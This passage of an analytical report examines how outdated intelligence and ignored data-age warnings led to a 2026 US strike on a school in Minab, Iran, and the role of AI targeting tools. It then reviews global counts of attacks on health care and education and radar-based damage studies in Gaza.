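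If the 90-day imagery rule for harm estimates, or a similar rule, still applied in 2026 and analysts followed it, someone had a recent image of the school. But harm estimates mainly cover what surrounds a target, and here the school was the target.

### An old database and its delayed successor

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. When an analyst elsewhere spots a change, someone has to tell the office responsible for the entry, and someone there has to type it in. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, according to The Decoder, and in the mid-2010s target data for Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

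It is unclear who was responsible for correcting the Minab entry. Each site in the database has an agency assigned to keep it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that for Minab this was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplies satellite imagery, which officers are supposed to use to update older entries. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. A minor building on a naval base could therefore go a long time without anyone looking at it carefully.

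The United States had made a similar mistake before. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and gave the military the wrong data. The airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

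The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with an automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies. MARS could have helped in Minab if it had connected the analyst's tool to the target record, but someone would still have had to decide that the note was right and change the building's code.

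#### Why the no-strike list did not help

The Minab school had a military code in the database, so a no-strike list drawn from that database would have left it out, as it would the imagined clinic filed as a depot office.

In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the pseudonymous blogger dolos suggests how the label survived. On this account, the whole compound had one identification number, and planners had marked an aimpoint on the future school building for a contingency plan against Iran's navy. The plan then sat unused while the building became a school. This is a guess, but it fits how the database works, and it would explain why reviewers who confirmed that the base was still active might have thought they had checked the school too.

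Staff could still have added the school to the no-strike list by hand. According to Michigan Public (2026), the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams helped draw up no-strike lists that included schools, until Hegseth cut the teams by 90%. A former Pentagon official quoted by Hürriyet Daily News called the strike a natural result of the administration's staff reductions. The cuts may have removed people who could have caught the error in the last months before the war, but they do not explain why the error had already lasted for years.

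### The checks before the strike

Senator Kaine's office (2026) released a letter to Hegseth that describes the school as on preselected "lists of verified targets". Reporting since the strike gives reason to doubt how thoroughly those targets were verified.

CNN reported in July 2026 that senior commanders had approved strikes in Iran despite warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains that the warnings were part of the platform where staff develop targets, and that they called for someone to re-verify the old intelligence. Cohen's follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two of the sources as saying that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets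 at the start of the war, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

If this is right, the software had marked the data as stale, which it had been for about a decade, and people with the authority to stop and check chose not to. The usual description of the strike as a case of stale data would then leave out the most important decision.

The one check meant to test the intelligence behind a target is optional vetting by outside agencies. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone requested this additional vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Three people familiar with the process told the Post, however, that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the campaign's speed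 and scale. Either agencies with access to current satellite images approved a building with a playground as a naval facility, or commanders went without this check.

Human reviewers probably checked the target at least once more before the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that they would normally go over such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for computer vision software to compare new and old images pixel by pixel. But reviewers who saw only the current image would have had little reason to suspect a change. It would be better to run the comparison on every target, since software can do it with little effort.

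Some early accounts pointed to a different mistake. One person told the Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missiles had hit the wrong building or planners had mistaken the school for the depot. The preliminary findings suggest that the school was mislabeled, rather than hit by missiles aimed at another building. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the school building itself as a military target, and that officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates.

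### What part AI played

Investigators examined AI's possible role from the start. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human one. They said the language model Claude does not create targets directly, but works with the Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

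By September the reported findings had changed. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti of Bloomberg's account of the internal inquiry, lists three causes: outdated intelligence, satellite images that were not updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. Both this account and what officials said in March could be true. Analysts could have created the wrong label, and others could later have failed to question it because it reached them through Maven.

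Excessive trust could mean that planners took Maven's ranking of a target as a sign that someone had verified it, or that they took the absence of a protected-site warning as evidence that the site was not protected. The age alerts point to a different problem, because people reportedly ignored them.

Accounts also conflict over where the target came from. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance while the United States planned the war. Klare writes that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, and attributes this finding to Central Command's preliminary assessment. But a former senior defense official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had been preparing for a war with Iran for decades.

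These accounts may differ less than they seem to. Defense One (2026) explains that Maven generates targets partly by cross-referencing the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. A building could therefore sit in the old database for years and then appear on a planner's screen as a new suggestion. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* warns that AI may have "laundered" the old classification into the strike plan by making it look more certain than it was. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures, though it did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. Both legal commentaries are drawing inferences about how such systems work, without evidence from the strike files.

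Albergotti disagrees with AI's critics and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. His argument is persuasive about what software could have done, but less so about the system planners actually used, which had access to a vast amount of data and still did not keep the school off the list.

The best-supported explanation is that people created the error and left it in the database, and that AI may have made the final checks less likely to catch it. AI probably also contributed by speeding up the strikes. Without software, the United States could not have struck so many targets on the first day, and the strike on a minor naval building might have waited until someone had looked at the target again. But commanders chose the pace, and they could have held back the targets with old data while striking the rest.

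### Was the strike unlawful?

The school was a civilian object. Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals, but when the Post asked for details, his office only referred to his remarks. The legal dispute is therefore about the mistake, and the main positions are that the United States failed in its duty to verify the target, that someone acted recklessly, or that the strike was an honest error. More than one could be true, because they concern different people and different rules.

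#### Failure to verify

To show that the attacker breached its duty to verify the target, a critic has to show that a feasible check would have revealed the school and that the attacker did not carry out that check properly. The critic does not have to show that anyone intended harm.

Just Security finds the strike difficult to reconcile with this duty. The building did not move, the United States could observe it freely, and commercial satellite images showed its new use. Human Rights Watch (2026) applies the same rule as customary law. The target was on a preselected list and its school features had been visible for years, which weakens the defense that no force can recheck thousands of targets on the eve of a war. That defense would be stronger for a target identified an hour before the strike. "Expediency" is also a weak excuse if waiting another day was feasible.

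This is the strongest of the three positions. It does not depend on AI's role or on the exact wording of the warnings.

#### An honest mistake

Under US legal doctrine, an attack can be lawful if the commander mistakenly believed the target was lawful, because commanders can act only on the information they have. Just Security notes that the belief must be reasonable as well as sincere.

Some of the people involved could probably meet this test. A ship's crew that received coordinates for a naval base had little reason to suspect a school. A military lawyer who saw only the database label could not have found the error by reading the file. The defense is much harder to make for anyone who saw an alert that the intelligence was old and approved the target without a new check. They would need to show that someone else had verified the building or that the alert gave them no real reason for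 concern.

#### Recklessness and war crimes

Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself. But Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo considers the failures in Minab so apparent that it would be difficult to argue that the people responsible did not at least consciously accept the risk of hitting civilians.

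For this to hold, someone must have been aware of a serious risk that the building was civilian and gone ahead anyway. The painted walls show that the risk was visible, but not that anyone with authority over the strike saw them. The warnings that CNN later reported are better evidence, because they suggest what commanders knew. But an alert that an entry is old is different from an alert that a building is a school. A commander might have thought that naval bases rarely move and that most old entries were still correct. The wording of the alerts and the number of targets that carried one would matter a great deal.

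Criminal liability would also depend on which court heard the case. According to a Just Security analysis, the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence would not be enough. The United States is not a party to the treaty. Commanders probably could not be held responsible, according to the same analysis, without evidence that they had been specifically warned of the misclassification. CNN's later report weakens that conclusion but does not overturn it, because the reported warnings were about the age of the data, not the misclassification.

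Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. The offense applies only to uniformed service members, so a civilian analyst could not be charged with it. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved multiple layers of potential missteps, which makes it harder to single out one person to charge.

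Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, and asks whether anyone could have learned the result of the first before the others were released. If so, the duty to cancel the attack would have applied. A father who was outside the school told the Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds. If he is right, nobody had time to reconsider, and the failure lay entirely in the planning.

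AI would not remove any of these duties. According to the Asser Institute, platforms of this kind let planners choose their datasets, and they also flag the age of the data and prompt planners to verify it again. Bo argues that failing to set up these platforms properly would breach the duty to take precautions. Better software may also raise the legal standard, because it is hard to argue that a check is infeasible when it takes seconds.

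### New procedures at Central Command

Central Command has since required staff to do more to review and refresh planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes a September Bloomberg report. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information to show civilian activity around a target.

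These changes address the right weakness because they bring in information from outside the target database. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases on its own. If an analyst uses it to discover a school and drops the target, the old military code remains until someone changes it by hand, and another command could import the entry into a new plan. The analyst's 2019 note failed for much the same reason.

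### Would a search of public maps have caught it?

Checking the target against public sources would have found nothing in 2013, when the building was still part of the base. By 2016, comparing satellite images would have shown the new wall and entrances, although a map might not yet have named the school. From 2017, anyone could have seen the play area on Google Earth.

By the time of the strike, the school also had what Just Security calls a "years-long online presence", and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. An automated search in February 2026 would therefore very probably have found the school, but only if it checked the coordinates of each aimpoint. A search for only the name or the center of the compound might have returned a naval base and reinforced the error.

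Finding the school might not have stopped the strike. An analyst had already found it in 2019, and commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts in 2026. A warning that there is a school at the aimpoint would be harder to dismiss than a warning that the data is old, especially if many targets carried the old-data warning. It would be safer still if the software blocked the target until a named person had resolved the discrepancy.

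The workload looks manageable for targets planned weeks or years in advance. Suppose a search flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and an analyst needed two hours to resolve each flag. The 50 flags would take 100 hours, or five hours each for a cell of 20 people.

The method would miss other errors. Some civilian sites may not be on any map, such as a school that opened last month, a clinic that has moved into a depot office, or a warehouse where displaced families are sleeping. The clinic beside the Minab school is a useful test because its walls date only from 2022, and a system would need to find both the clinic and the school. In a war zone, public information may be hardest to update where people are moving most.

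Maps and websites are little help in catching mistakes about people or vehicles. In August 2021, US forces struck a car in Kabul after mistaking the water jugs people were loading into it for explosives. The Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias, as Just Security recounts.

Public information can also be wrong. 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts* describes an anonymous account on X that misidentified a quarry in Yemen as an underground base of the Houthi armed group. Days later, an alleged US strike on the quarry killed eight people. Central Command denied that it uses such posts to select targets, and the timing alone does not prove otherwise. But a system that takes in more open-source material could pick up such errors. An enemy could also falsely list a missile store as a school, and after a few such tricks analysts might start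 to dismiss genuine school listings. Under the safest rule, public information could delay a strike until someone had checked the information, but could never justify a strike.

A cross-check also has no effect when planners already know what the building is. The Israeli military, for example, called al-Taba'een a school in the title of its statement about the strike.

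## What the counts of attacks on health care and education show

The strike on the Minab school, which killed more than 150 people, is one incident under the rules of the main global count of attacks on education. So is an unexploded shell that soldiers find in a schoolyard and defuse. Many of the incidents in counts of attacks on hospitals and schools are not strikes, yet advocates often cite the totals as proof that protection for these sites is collapsing.

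### Health care in 2025

Two organizations keep global counts of attacks on health care. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition, a group of health and human rights organizations, publishes the broader count in its annual report, *Care in the Crosshairs*, using data that Insecurity Insight collects. The report defines an incident as any act of violence against health care or obstruction of it, so a bombed hospital, a looted pharmacy and a nurse arrested at a checkpoint each count once.

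The coalition recorded 2,546 incidents in 33 countries in 2025, down from 3,623 in 2024. At least 790 of them damaged or destroyed hospitals, clinics or other health facilities, and 455 health workers died. The co-chairs' letter at the front of the report mistakenly describes the 790 as hospitals and places all the incidents in 21 countries, which is the number of countries with their own chapter.

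Most of the fall came from one place.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied Palestinian territory | 1,463 | 625 | −838 (−57%) |
| Everywhere else | 2,160 | 1,921 | −239 (−11%) |
| All incidents | 3,623 | 2,546 | −1,077 (−30%) |

The occupied Palestinian territory accounts for 78% of the global fall, and the coalition attributes the decline largely to the ceasefire in Gaza. Violence against health care rose in 13 countries. The lower total is therefore poor evidence that armed forces in general took more care around hospitals.

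State forces were responsible for 1,625 incidents, or 64%, and nonstate armed groups for 803. More than 80% of the state incidents happened outside the attacking state's territory. The coalition attributes the vast majority of those to Israeli forces in the Middle East and Russian forces in Ukraine.

### The World Health Organization's count

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run its own surveillance system since December 2017. WHO's *Stopping attacks on health care* defines an attack as any verbal or physical violence, obstruction or threat of violence that interferes with health services during an emergency. The coalition bases its count on the same definition, but WHO recorded 1,426 attacks in 2025, a little over half the coalition's total.

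The gap comes partly from how each organization gets its reports. The coalition compiles open sources and information from partner agencies. In the WHO's system, a field office or partner organization submits a form, and the WHO's country office then tries to verify the incident. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes four levels of certainty:

- A rumor is something like a social media claim with no further proof. The WHO keeps it in an internal file and does not publish it.
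- A possible attack rests on evidence such as media reports.
- A probable attack has, for example, one eyewitness or two secondary sources.
- A confirmed attack has stronger evidence, such as direct observation.

These levels measure how sure the WHO is that an attack happened, not whether it was deliberate or unlawful. The WHO does not attribute blame because it is not an investigation agency, CTV News reports. The coalition names alleged perpetrators where it can. The International Peace Institute's *Strengthening Data to Protect* (2022) found the two systems difficult to compare because they cover different countries in different depth.

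They also count deaths differently. The coalition's headline figure covers health workers, whereas the WHO's includes patients and others. Euronews (2026) cites an earlier version of the WHO's 2025 data, which recorded 1,348 attacks and 1,981 deaths, 1,620 of them in Sudan. According to the WHO, an assault on a maternity hospital in El Fasher in October 2025 killed more than 460 patients, relatives and other civilians. That assault could account for more than a quarter of those deaths in Sudan, but its victims would not appear among the coalition's 455 health workers.

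Sudan also shows that the number of attacks can be a poor measure of their severity. WHO's *Attacks push Sudan’s health system to the brink* (2026) reports 72 attacks and 200 deaths in 2024, then 65 attacks and 1,620 deaths in 2025. The number of attacks fell by about a tenth, while average deaths per attack rose from about three to 25.

### Education: 8,566 or 9,259?

The fullest count of attacks on education is in *Education under Attack 2026* (Bachta and Pearce, 2026), the biennial report of the Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack. It records 8,566 incidents in 28 countries at war in 2024 and 2025, over 40% more than in the previous two years.

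Published versions of the total differ. The report's two components, 6,650 attacks and 1,912 cases of military use of schools and universities, add up to 8,562, four short of the stated total. *Violent attacks on schools, pupils and staff around the world* (Johnson, 2026), in the Guardian, gives 8,556, which looks like a slip, and Human Rights Watch rounds down to 8,500. In September 2026 the coalition's website carried a statement by the Education Above All Foundation (2026), one of the report's funders, which gives a total of 9,259, an increase of more than 50%, and puts military use at more than 2,100 cases. A UN News story carried by allAfrica (2026) repeats the new total and puts attacks on schools above 3,600. Neither text explains the revision, and both still give the number of people harmed as 10,600.

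The exact total in the report published in June is therefore 8,566, and 9,259 is a later figure for the same period. The breakdown below comes from the June edition.

| Type of incident | Number | Share of 8,566 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on schools | more than 3,000 | more than a third |
| Attacks on school students, teachers and staff | about 2,990 | 35% |
| Military use of schools and universities | about 1,912 | 22% |
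| Attacks on higher education | at least 377 | 4% |

The coalition also tracks child recruitment and sexual violence at school or on the way there, but it often lacks the information to count the cases.

Bachta and Pearce count some incidents as attacks on schools even if no school was hit. These include air and ground strikes in "reasonable proximity" to a school, explosives found on the grounds, and closures after a threat against a particular school. If a strike hits a school that armed forces are using, however, the researchers record only the military use, because the presence of fighters can make the building a lawful target. The attack figures therefore omit all strikes on schools in military use, including unlawful ones. The researchers include every incident that fits their definitions, whether or not it broke the law, so the total is not a count of violations.

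### Military use and the rise in the total

Military use of schools nearly doubled, from around 1,000 cases in the previous two years to 1,912. That rise accounted for roughly 900 of the 2,500 or so additional incidents, more than a third of the increase. In these cases, soldiers or fighters moved into a school, whether or not anyone fired at it.

Most of the reported cases of military use of schools may come from a single country. Common Dreams (2026) quotes a figure of about 1,200 schools in military use in Ethiopia from the report's country profiles. That is consistent with the companion website, the Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack's *Education Under Attack 2026* (2026), which lists 1,243 incidents of all kinds in Ethiopia. If the figure is right, the other 27 countries had only about 700 cases between them, and the global total depends heavily on Ethiopia's count. The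 total is probably too low, because researchers take the highest number of schools occupied at the same time, which can leave out schools that troops left before that peak or entered after it.

Military use still matters for target drift, because it gives an attacker a reason, true or not, to suspect the next school.

### Separating strikes from arrests and looting

Only some of these incidents involve a weapon aimed at a place, which is the kind of attack a targeting process produces.

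The coalition's figures on drones give a rough estimate of the number of strikes on health care. It recorded 410 incidents in 2025 in which drones delivered explosives, 34% of all incidents involving explosive weapons. That implies about 1,200 incidents with explosive weapons, a little under half of all recorded incidents. In 2024, 286 drone incidents made up 16%, which implies about 1,800. These estimates include shelling, missiles and homemade bombs as well as strikes from aircraft.

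Incidents involving explosive weapons fell by about a third, while those involving drones rose by 43%. Most of the rise was in Ukraine, where drone incidents went from 137 to 296. In Sudan they went from three to 24, a 700% increase from a small base. Worldwide, drone strikes damaged or destroyed health facilities 246 times and killed 37 health workers.

Most of the other health care incidents involved violence that better target verification would not have prevented. Armed groups looted facilities and medicines in 21 countries, especially in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Forces or armed groups took over health facilities in seven countries, with almost half of the cases in Myanmar. Of the 263 health workers arrested, more than a quarter were in Ethiopia, where the army detained them during nationwide protests over issues such as pay and working conditions.

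Arrests make up an even larger share of the education figures. The companion website counts more than 7,000 students and staff detained or arrested, around two-thirds of the 10,600 people harmed. India accounts for 6,734 of those harmed, and no other country on the site reaches 1,000. *Steep increase in violent attacks on education globally* (Greenfield, 2026) describes Indian police detaining about 150 students at one protest against a state governor's visit. The coalition profiled 28 countries and found attacks in 55 others. Newcomers to the second group, such as Canada and Portugal, were added because of violence or arrests connected with pro-Palestinian protests, so the frequently quoted figure of 83 countries is not the number of countries where armies bomb schools.

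The coalition identified explosive weapons in at least 1,200 attacks on education over the two years, including at least 320 involving drones. The real number is probably higher, because some of the sources record only totals, not the weapon used in each attack. Ukraine had around 900 attacks on schools and Palestine at least 590, and most of these probably involved explosives.

### Figures for 2026

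The WHO recorded more than 900 attacks on health care, with at least 900 deaths, between January and mid-August 2026, according to Arise News (2026). That is about four attacks a day, almost exactly the pace of 2025. The WHO's list of places hit this year includes Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine.

The WHO had verified 186 attacks on health care in Ukraine in 2026 when its total since the full-scale invasion reached 3,000. Those 186 attacks killed 15 people and injured at least 81. Deaths rose almost fourfold from the same period of 2025, but only from about four to 15, and a single missile could change a number that small.

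In Sudan, the WHO recorded five attacks on health care in the first 50 days of 2026, which killed 69 people and injured 49 (Oman Observer, *Attacks on Sudan healthcare facilities killed 69 this year, says WHO*, 2026). Three of the five were on medical centers in South Kordofan, where the fighting was heavy.

Insecurity Insight's *March 2026 Education in Danger Monthly News Brief* (2026) describes US and Israeli strikes on many schools, universities and research facilities across several Iranian provinces, and reports that Iranian forces occupied an unspecified number of schools and universities. The legality of a strike on a particular school depends partly on whether Iranian forces had already occupied it. The Global Coalition's figure of 156 attacks on education in Lebanon covers 2024 and 2025, so it can serve only as a baseline for the fighting since.

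Insecurity Insight's *April 2026 Education in Danger Monthly News Brief* (2026) counted at least 568 attacks on education in 25 countries from January to April, and at least 355 cases of damage to a kindergarten, school or university. The attacks averaged 142 a month, below the 168 a month that the group recorded in 2025, although late reports may close the gap.

### Why a total can rise or fall on its own

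All of these organizations think they miss attacks, and they almost certainly do. If a village clinic is burned down in a region with no telephone service, people outside may never hear of it. Pearce, the education report's lead author, told Greenfield that researchers face "an increasing number of blind spots" as humanitarian workers lose access and governments cut communications.

The undercount changes over time, so comparisons between years are unreliable. Cuts to US foreign aid in 2025 closed health services in several war zones, which removed many of the people who used to report attacks. The health coalition warns that some apparent declines probably reflect this loss. The education coalition says the same may be true in countries where its own figures fell, including Mali and Niger.

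Better reporting, by contrast, raises the counts. Insecurity Insight recorded a monthly average of 32 attacks on education in 2017–2022 and 168 in 2025. The group attributes the rise to improved open-source reporting as well as to more attacks, but does not estimate how much each contributed. The fivefold rise in recorded attacks could therefore reflect a much smaller rise in actual attacks.

UN-verified figures avoid some of this because the UN checks each incident before counting it. UNESCO reports 1,265 verified attacks on schools in 2024 and 1,680 in 2025, a 33% increase, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO warns of continued rise in attacks on schools worldwide* (2026). This is better evidence of a real increase than the education report's 40%, because it leaves out arrests on campuses and military use. The count still depends on whether UN staff could reach the sites.

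The datasets also overlap, so adding their totals together would count some attacks twice. *Unrelenting Violence* (2022), the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's report for 2021, included attacks that the WHO had confirmed in ten countries. Bachta and Pearce combine individual reports with totals from UN agencies and other groups, and look for matching dates and areas to find duplicates. That is harder when a source publishes only an annual figure. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the health coalition's checks, because one partner, the International NGO Safety Organisation, asked for its incidents from 16 countries to be left out of the public data.

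A more basic problem is that none of the totals comes with a denominator, such as the number of strikes the attacker carried out or the number of working hospitals and schools within reach of the fighting. Suppose an air force hits 10 hospitals in 1,000 strikes one year and 15 in 3,000 the next. The count rises by 50%, but the share of strikes that hit a hospital falls from 1% to 0.5%.

Counts of attacks can also fall because little is left to destroy. Greenfield reports that Israeli attacks on higher education in Gaza and the West Bank fell from 27 in 2024 to three in 2025, which Pearce attributed to there being no universities left to attack. According to UNICEF (2026), nearly 98% of school buildings in Gaza had been damaged by April 2026, so a low count of attacks on schools there in future would be weak evidence of restraint.

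### No record of AI use

None of these datasets records whether AI was used to select a target, so they cannot show whether AI caused a rise or fall in recorded attacks. WHO's *Attacks on health care initiative* lists the details WHO makes public, including the date, country, type of attack and level of certainty. Insecurity Insight also records weapons and alleged perpetrators. Such data can show that a drone hit a clinic, but not whether software suggested the clinic, an analyst picked it from an old list, or the pilot chose it on the spot.

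The rise in drone incidents does not by itself show that AI-assisted strikes have increased, because a person can choose the target and steer the drone throughout.

The counts can change sharply for reasons other than the use of AI. Israel had the Gospel and Lavender targeting systems before 2024, yet recorded attacks on health care in the occupied Palestinian territory fell by 57% in 2025, largely because of a ceasefire. If the war had intensified instead, the count would probably have risen with the same software in use.

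### Ten years of Resolution 2286

In May 2016 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2286, which condemned attacks on health care in war and demanded better reporting, investigation and accountability. The resolution restated protections that already bound the warring parties, and called on states to reform military doctrine and training and strengthen protections in their own laws. Ten years later, the health coalition's co-chairs see "a decade of little progress".

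They point partly to the number of attacks, which remained far above the ten-year annual average in 2025. This is the weaker part of their case. The WHO's system started 19 months after the resolution, so it has no earlier figures for comparison, and the coalition's public map goes back only to January 2016. Reporting has probably improved since then, and new wars have begun in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The resolution may have prevented some attacks even though the total rose.

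According to the coalition, no state has yet reported the specific steps it took to carry out the resolution. UN News' *An attack on healthcare every six hours* (2026) reports that nobody has been held accountable for any of the more than 10,400 attacks the WHO has recorded since 2018. Many of those attacks were threats or obstruction that would never have reached a war crimes court, but others killed about 5,700 people. If nobody has been held accountable, investigations must have failed or never started in many serious cases.

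There is therefore good evidence that the resolution led to few of the reforms and prosecutions it called for, but it remains unproven that it had little effect on the violence itself. The coalition also accuses states of reinterpreting the law to give themselves "greater license to kill", and wants willing governments to form an alliance that would restrict arms transfers and impose sanctions on attackers. To do this, governments would have to name who carried out an attack, and the WHO's records do not include that information.

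## Whether hospitals and schools were hit more often than chance would explain

Satellite images show both damaged and intact hospitals and schools, so researchers can use them to calculate the share that was damaged, which counts of attacks alone can't provide. The images also show whether other buildings nearby were damaged. Most of this research covers Gaza in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

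Researchers first map every protected site in the area, preferably from more than one source. They compare satellite data from before and after the fighting to find damage, then mark it on the map. Next, they choose a comparison group, such as all other buildings, and compare the share damaged in each group. Some also test for clustering, where damaged sites tend to have damaged neighbors. Many skip the comparison group, but without one a damage rate cannot show whether hospitals were damaged more or less often than homes.

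The percentage of buildings damaged depends on how many prewar buildings are counted as well as on the damage. Jamon Van Den Hoek, a geographer at Oregon State University whose team maps war damage, said in an interview with Deen Sharp published in 2026 that groups agree on how many buildings in Gaza are damaged but publish very different percentages, because some start from shorter lists of prewar buildings. For example, 120,000 damaged buildings are 80% of a list of 150,000 but 60% of a list of 200,000.

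### How radar detects a damaged building

Analysts can search for damage by eye in photographs taken from above. The UN's satellite center does this with commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters of ground. This takes time, clouds can hide the ground, and researchers cannot always get the images. Radar works at night and through cloud, and the European Space Agency gives away radar data from its Sentinel-1 satellites.

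A radar satellite sends out pulses and records the echoes. Each echo has a phase, the point in its wave cycle at which it arrives back, which depends on the exact distance to the walls and corners that reflected it. If nothing on the ground has moved when the satellite next passes along the same orbit, the phases are nearly the same. Coherence measures this similarity. It stays high month after month for a standing building. If the building collapses, the rubble reflects the pulses from new positions, and coherence drops and stays low.

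Van Den Hoek and his colleague Corey Scher used a year of prewar images to find the parts of Gaza where coherence was high and steady. They then flagged places where it fell after October 7 by more than ordinary variation could explain. The method needs prewar images, and Van Den Hoek told Sharp that Sentinel-1 had collected almost none of Sudan before the war there, so his team had to use commercial radar data that covered less ground and fewer dates.

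Sentinel-1 views the ground at an angle, so it can detect a collapsed wall under an intact roof, according to Undark's *In Gaza, Satellites Show 157,200 Damaged or Destroyed Buildings*. It is worse at detecting damage to small, isolated buildings such as farm sheds. Its radar doesn't show whether a bomb, a shell or a bulldozer did the damage, and it could miss a fire that gutted a ward but left the walls standing. The coherence data for Gaza came in cells 40 meters wide, which can each cover several houses, so damage to one building may be recorded as damage to its neighbor.

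A hospital can also close without damage that radar can detect. The Patient's Friends Society Hospital in Gaza City went out of service on November 2, 2023, when it ran out of fuel. *Hospital Functionality in the Gaza Strip* (Mills, Asi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses WHO records of hospital services up to October 2024.

### Gaza's first 46 days

Asi, Mills and colleagues (2024), including Van Den Hoek and Scher, used radar to study damage in Gaza from October 7 to November 22, 2023. In their study, published in Conflict and Health, they mapped health sites, education sites from kindergartens to universities, and water points such as wells and taps. They counted a site as damaged if any part of its outline overlapped with damage on the radar map, and as functionally destroyed if at least half of the outline did. They took the 50% threshold from US military guidance on assessing bomb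 damage.

| Type of site | Sites mapped | Any damage | At least half damaged | Damage on site or within 50 meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 97 | 59 (60.8%) | 34 (35.1%) | 76 (78.4%) |
| Education | 475 | 324 (68.2%) | 191 (40.2%) | 392 (82.5%) |
| Water | 152 | 64 (42.1%) | 56 (36.8%) | 89 (58.6%) |

In the two northern governorates, 39 of 49 health sites (80%) had damage. In the three southern ones, where Israel had told northern residents to go, 20 of 48 (42%) did.

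Nobody could survey the sites on the ground, so Asi and colleagues checked an earlier version of their radar-based map against the UN satellite center's. The radar had detected 68% of the damaged locations that the UN's analysts found. This check doesn't show how many of the radar's detections were false.

The results also depend heavily on the rule for counting a site as damaged. Under the "any damage" rule, a hospital complex with one broken annex counts in full. Undark reports that when Van Den Hoek and Scher estimated damage to all buildings in Gaza, they counted a building only if the radar showed damage across at least 99% of it. Rates based on these two rules can't be compared, and Asi and colleagues did not calculate a rate for homes or shops under their own rule. Their figures are good evidence of very widespread damage to civilian sites, but they can't show whether a school was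 more likely to be damaged than the apartment block next to it.

### The clustering test

Asi and colleagues then tested for clustering with a statistic called global Moran's I:

I = (N / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

N is the number of sites, xᵢ is the percentage of site i that is damaged, and x̄ is the average of xᵢ over all sites. The weight wᵢⱼ is larger for sites that are closer together, and W is the sum of the weights. Two nearby sites raise the result if both have more damage than average or both have less. A result near zero means that damage at one site does not help predict damage at nearby sites.

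The results were 0.38 for health sites, 0.43 for education and 0.54 for water. Clustering this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Harvard's FXB Center for Health and Human Rights said the assault "was not random" in the headline of *New study of satellite data shows Israel's assault on hospitals* (2024), its press release on the paper.

That is true only in the narrow sense that damaged schools tended to be near other damaged schools, which is likely in any war where some districts see more fighting than others. Suppose five schools in a bombed northern district all have damage, and five in a quiet southern district have none. The test's score, Moran's I, will be high whether the bombing also destroyed every home around the northern schools or hit only the schools. A negative score would mean that damaged and intact sites tended to alternate. Asi and colleagues write that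 it would suggest the attacker avoided such sites, but an air force that spared most schools and damaged a few in one battle zone would still get a positive score.

The course of the war probably explains much of the clustering. *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, published in December 2025, maps the destruction in Gaza in 12-day steps using public radar data. After the first wave of airstrikes, the damage was mostly in the north, which Israel had ordered people to leave. The damage then closely followed the ground troops through Gaza City and later into Shuja'iyya and Khan Yunis.

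Asi and colleagues accept that their data "cannot determine intentionality", but argue that such strong clustering suggests possible direct attacks as part of a program of collective punishment. The clustering doesn't support that inference. The other evidence they cite offers better support, such as statements by Israeli officials and the lack of proof that fighters were using so many sites.

If one battle damages ten neighboring schools, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so a margin of error calculated without adjusting for this clustering will be too narrow.

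### Nine damaged medical sites out of 106

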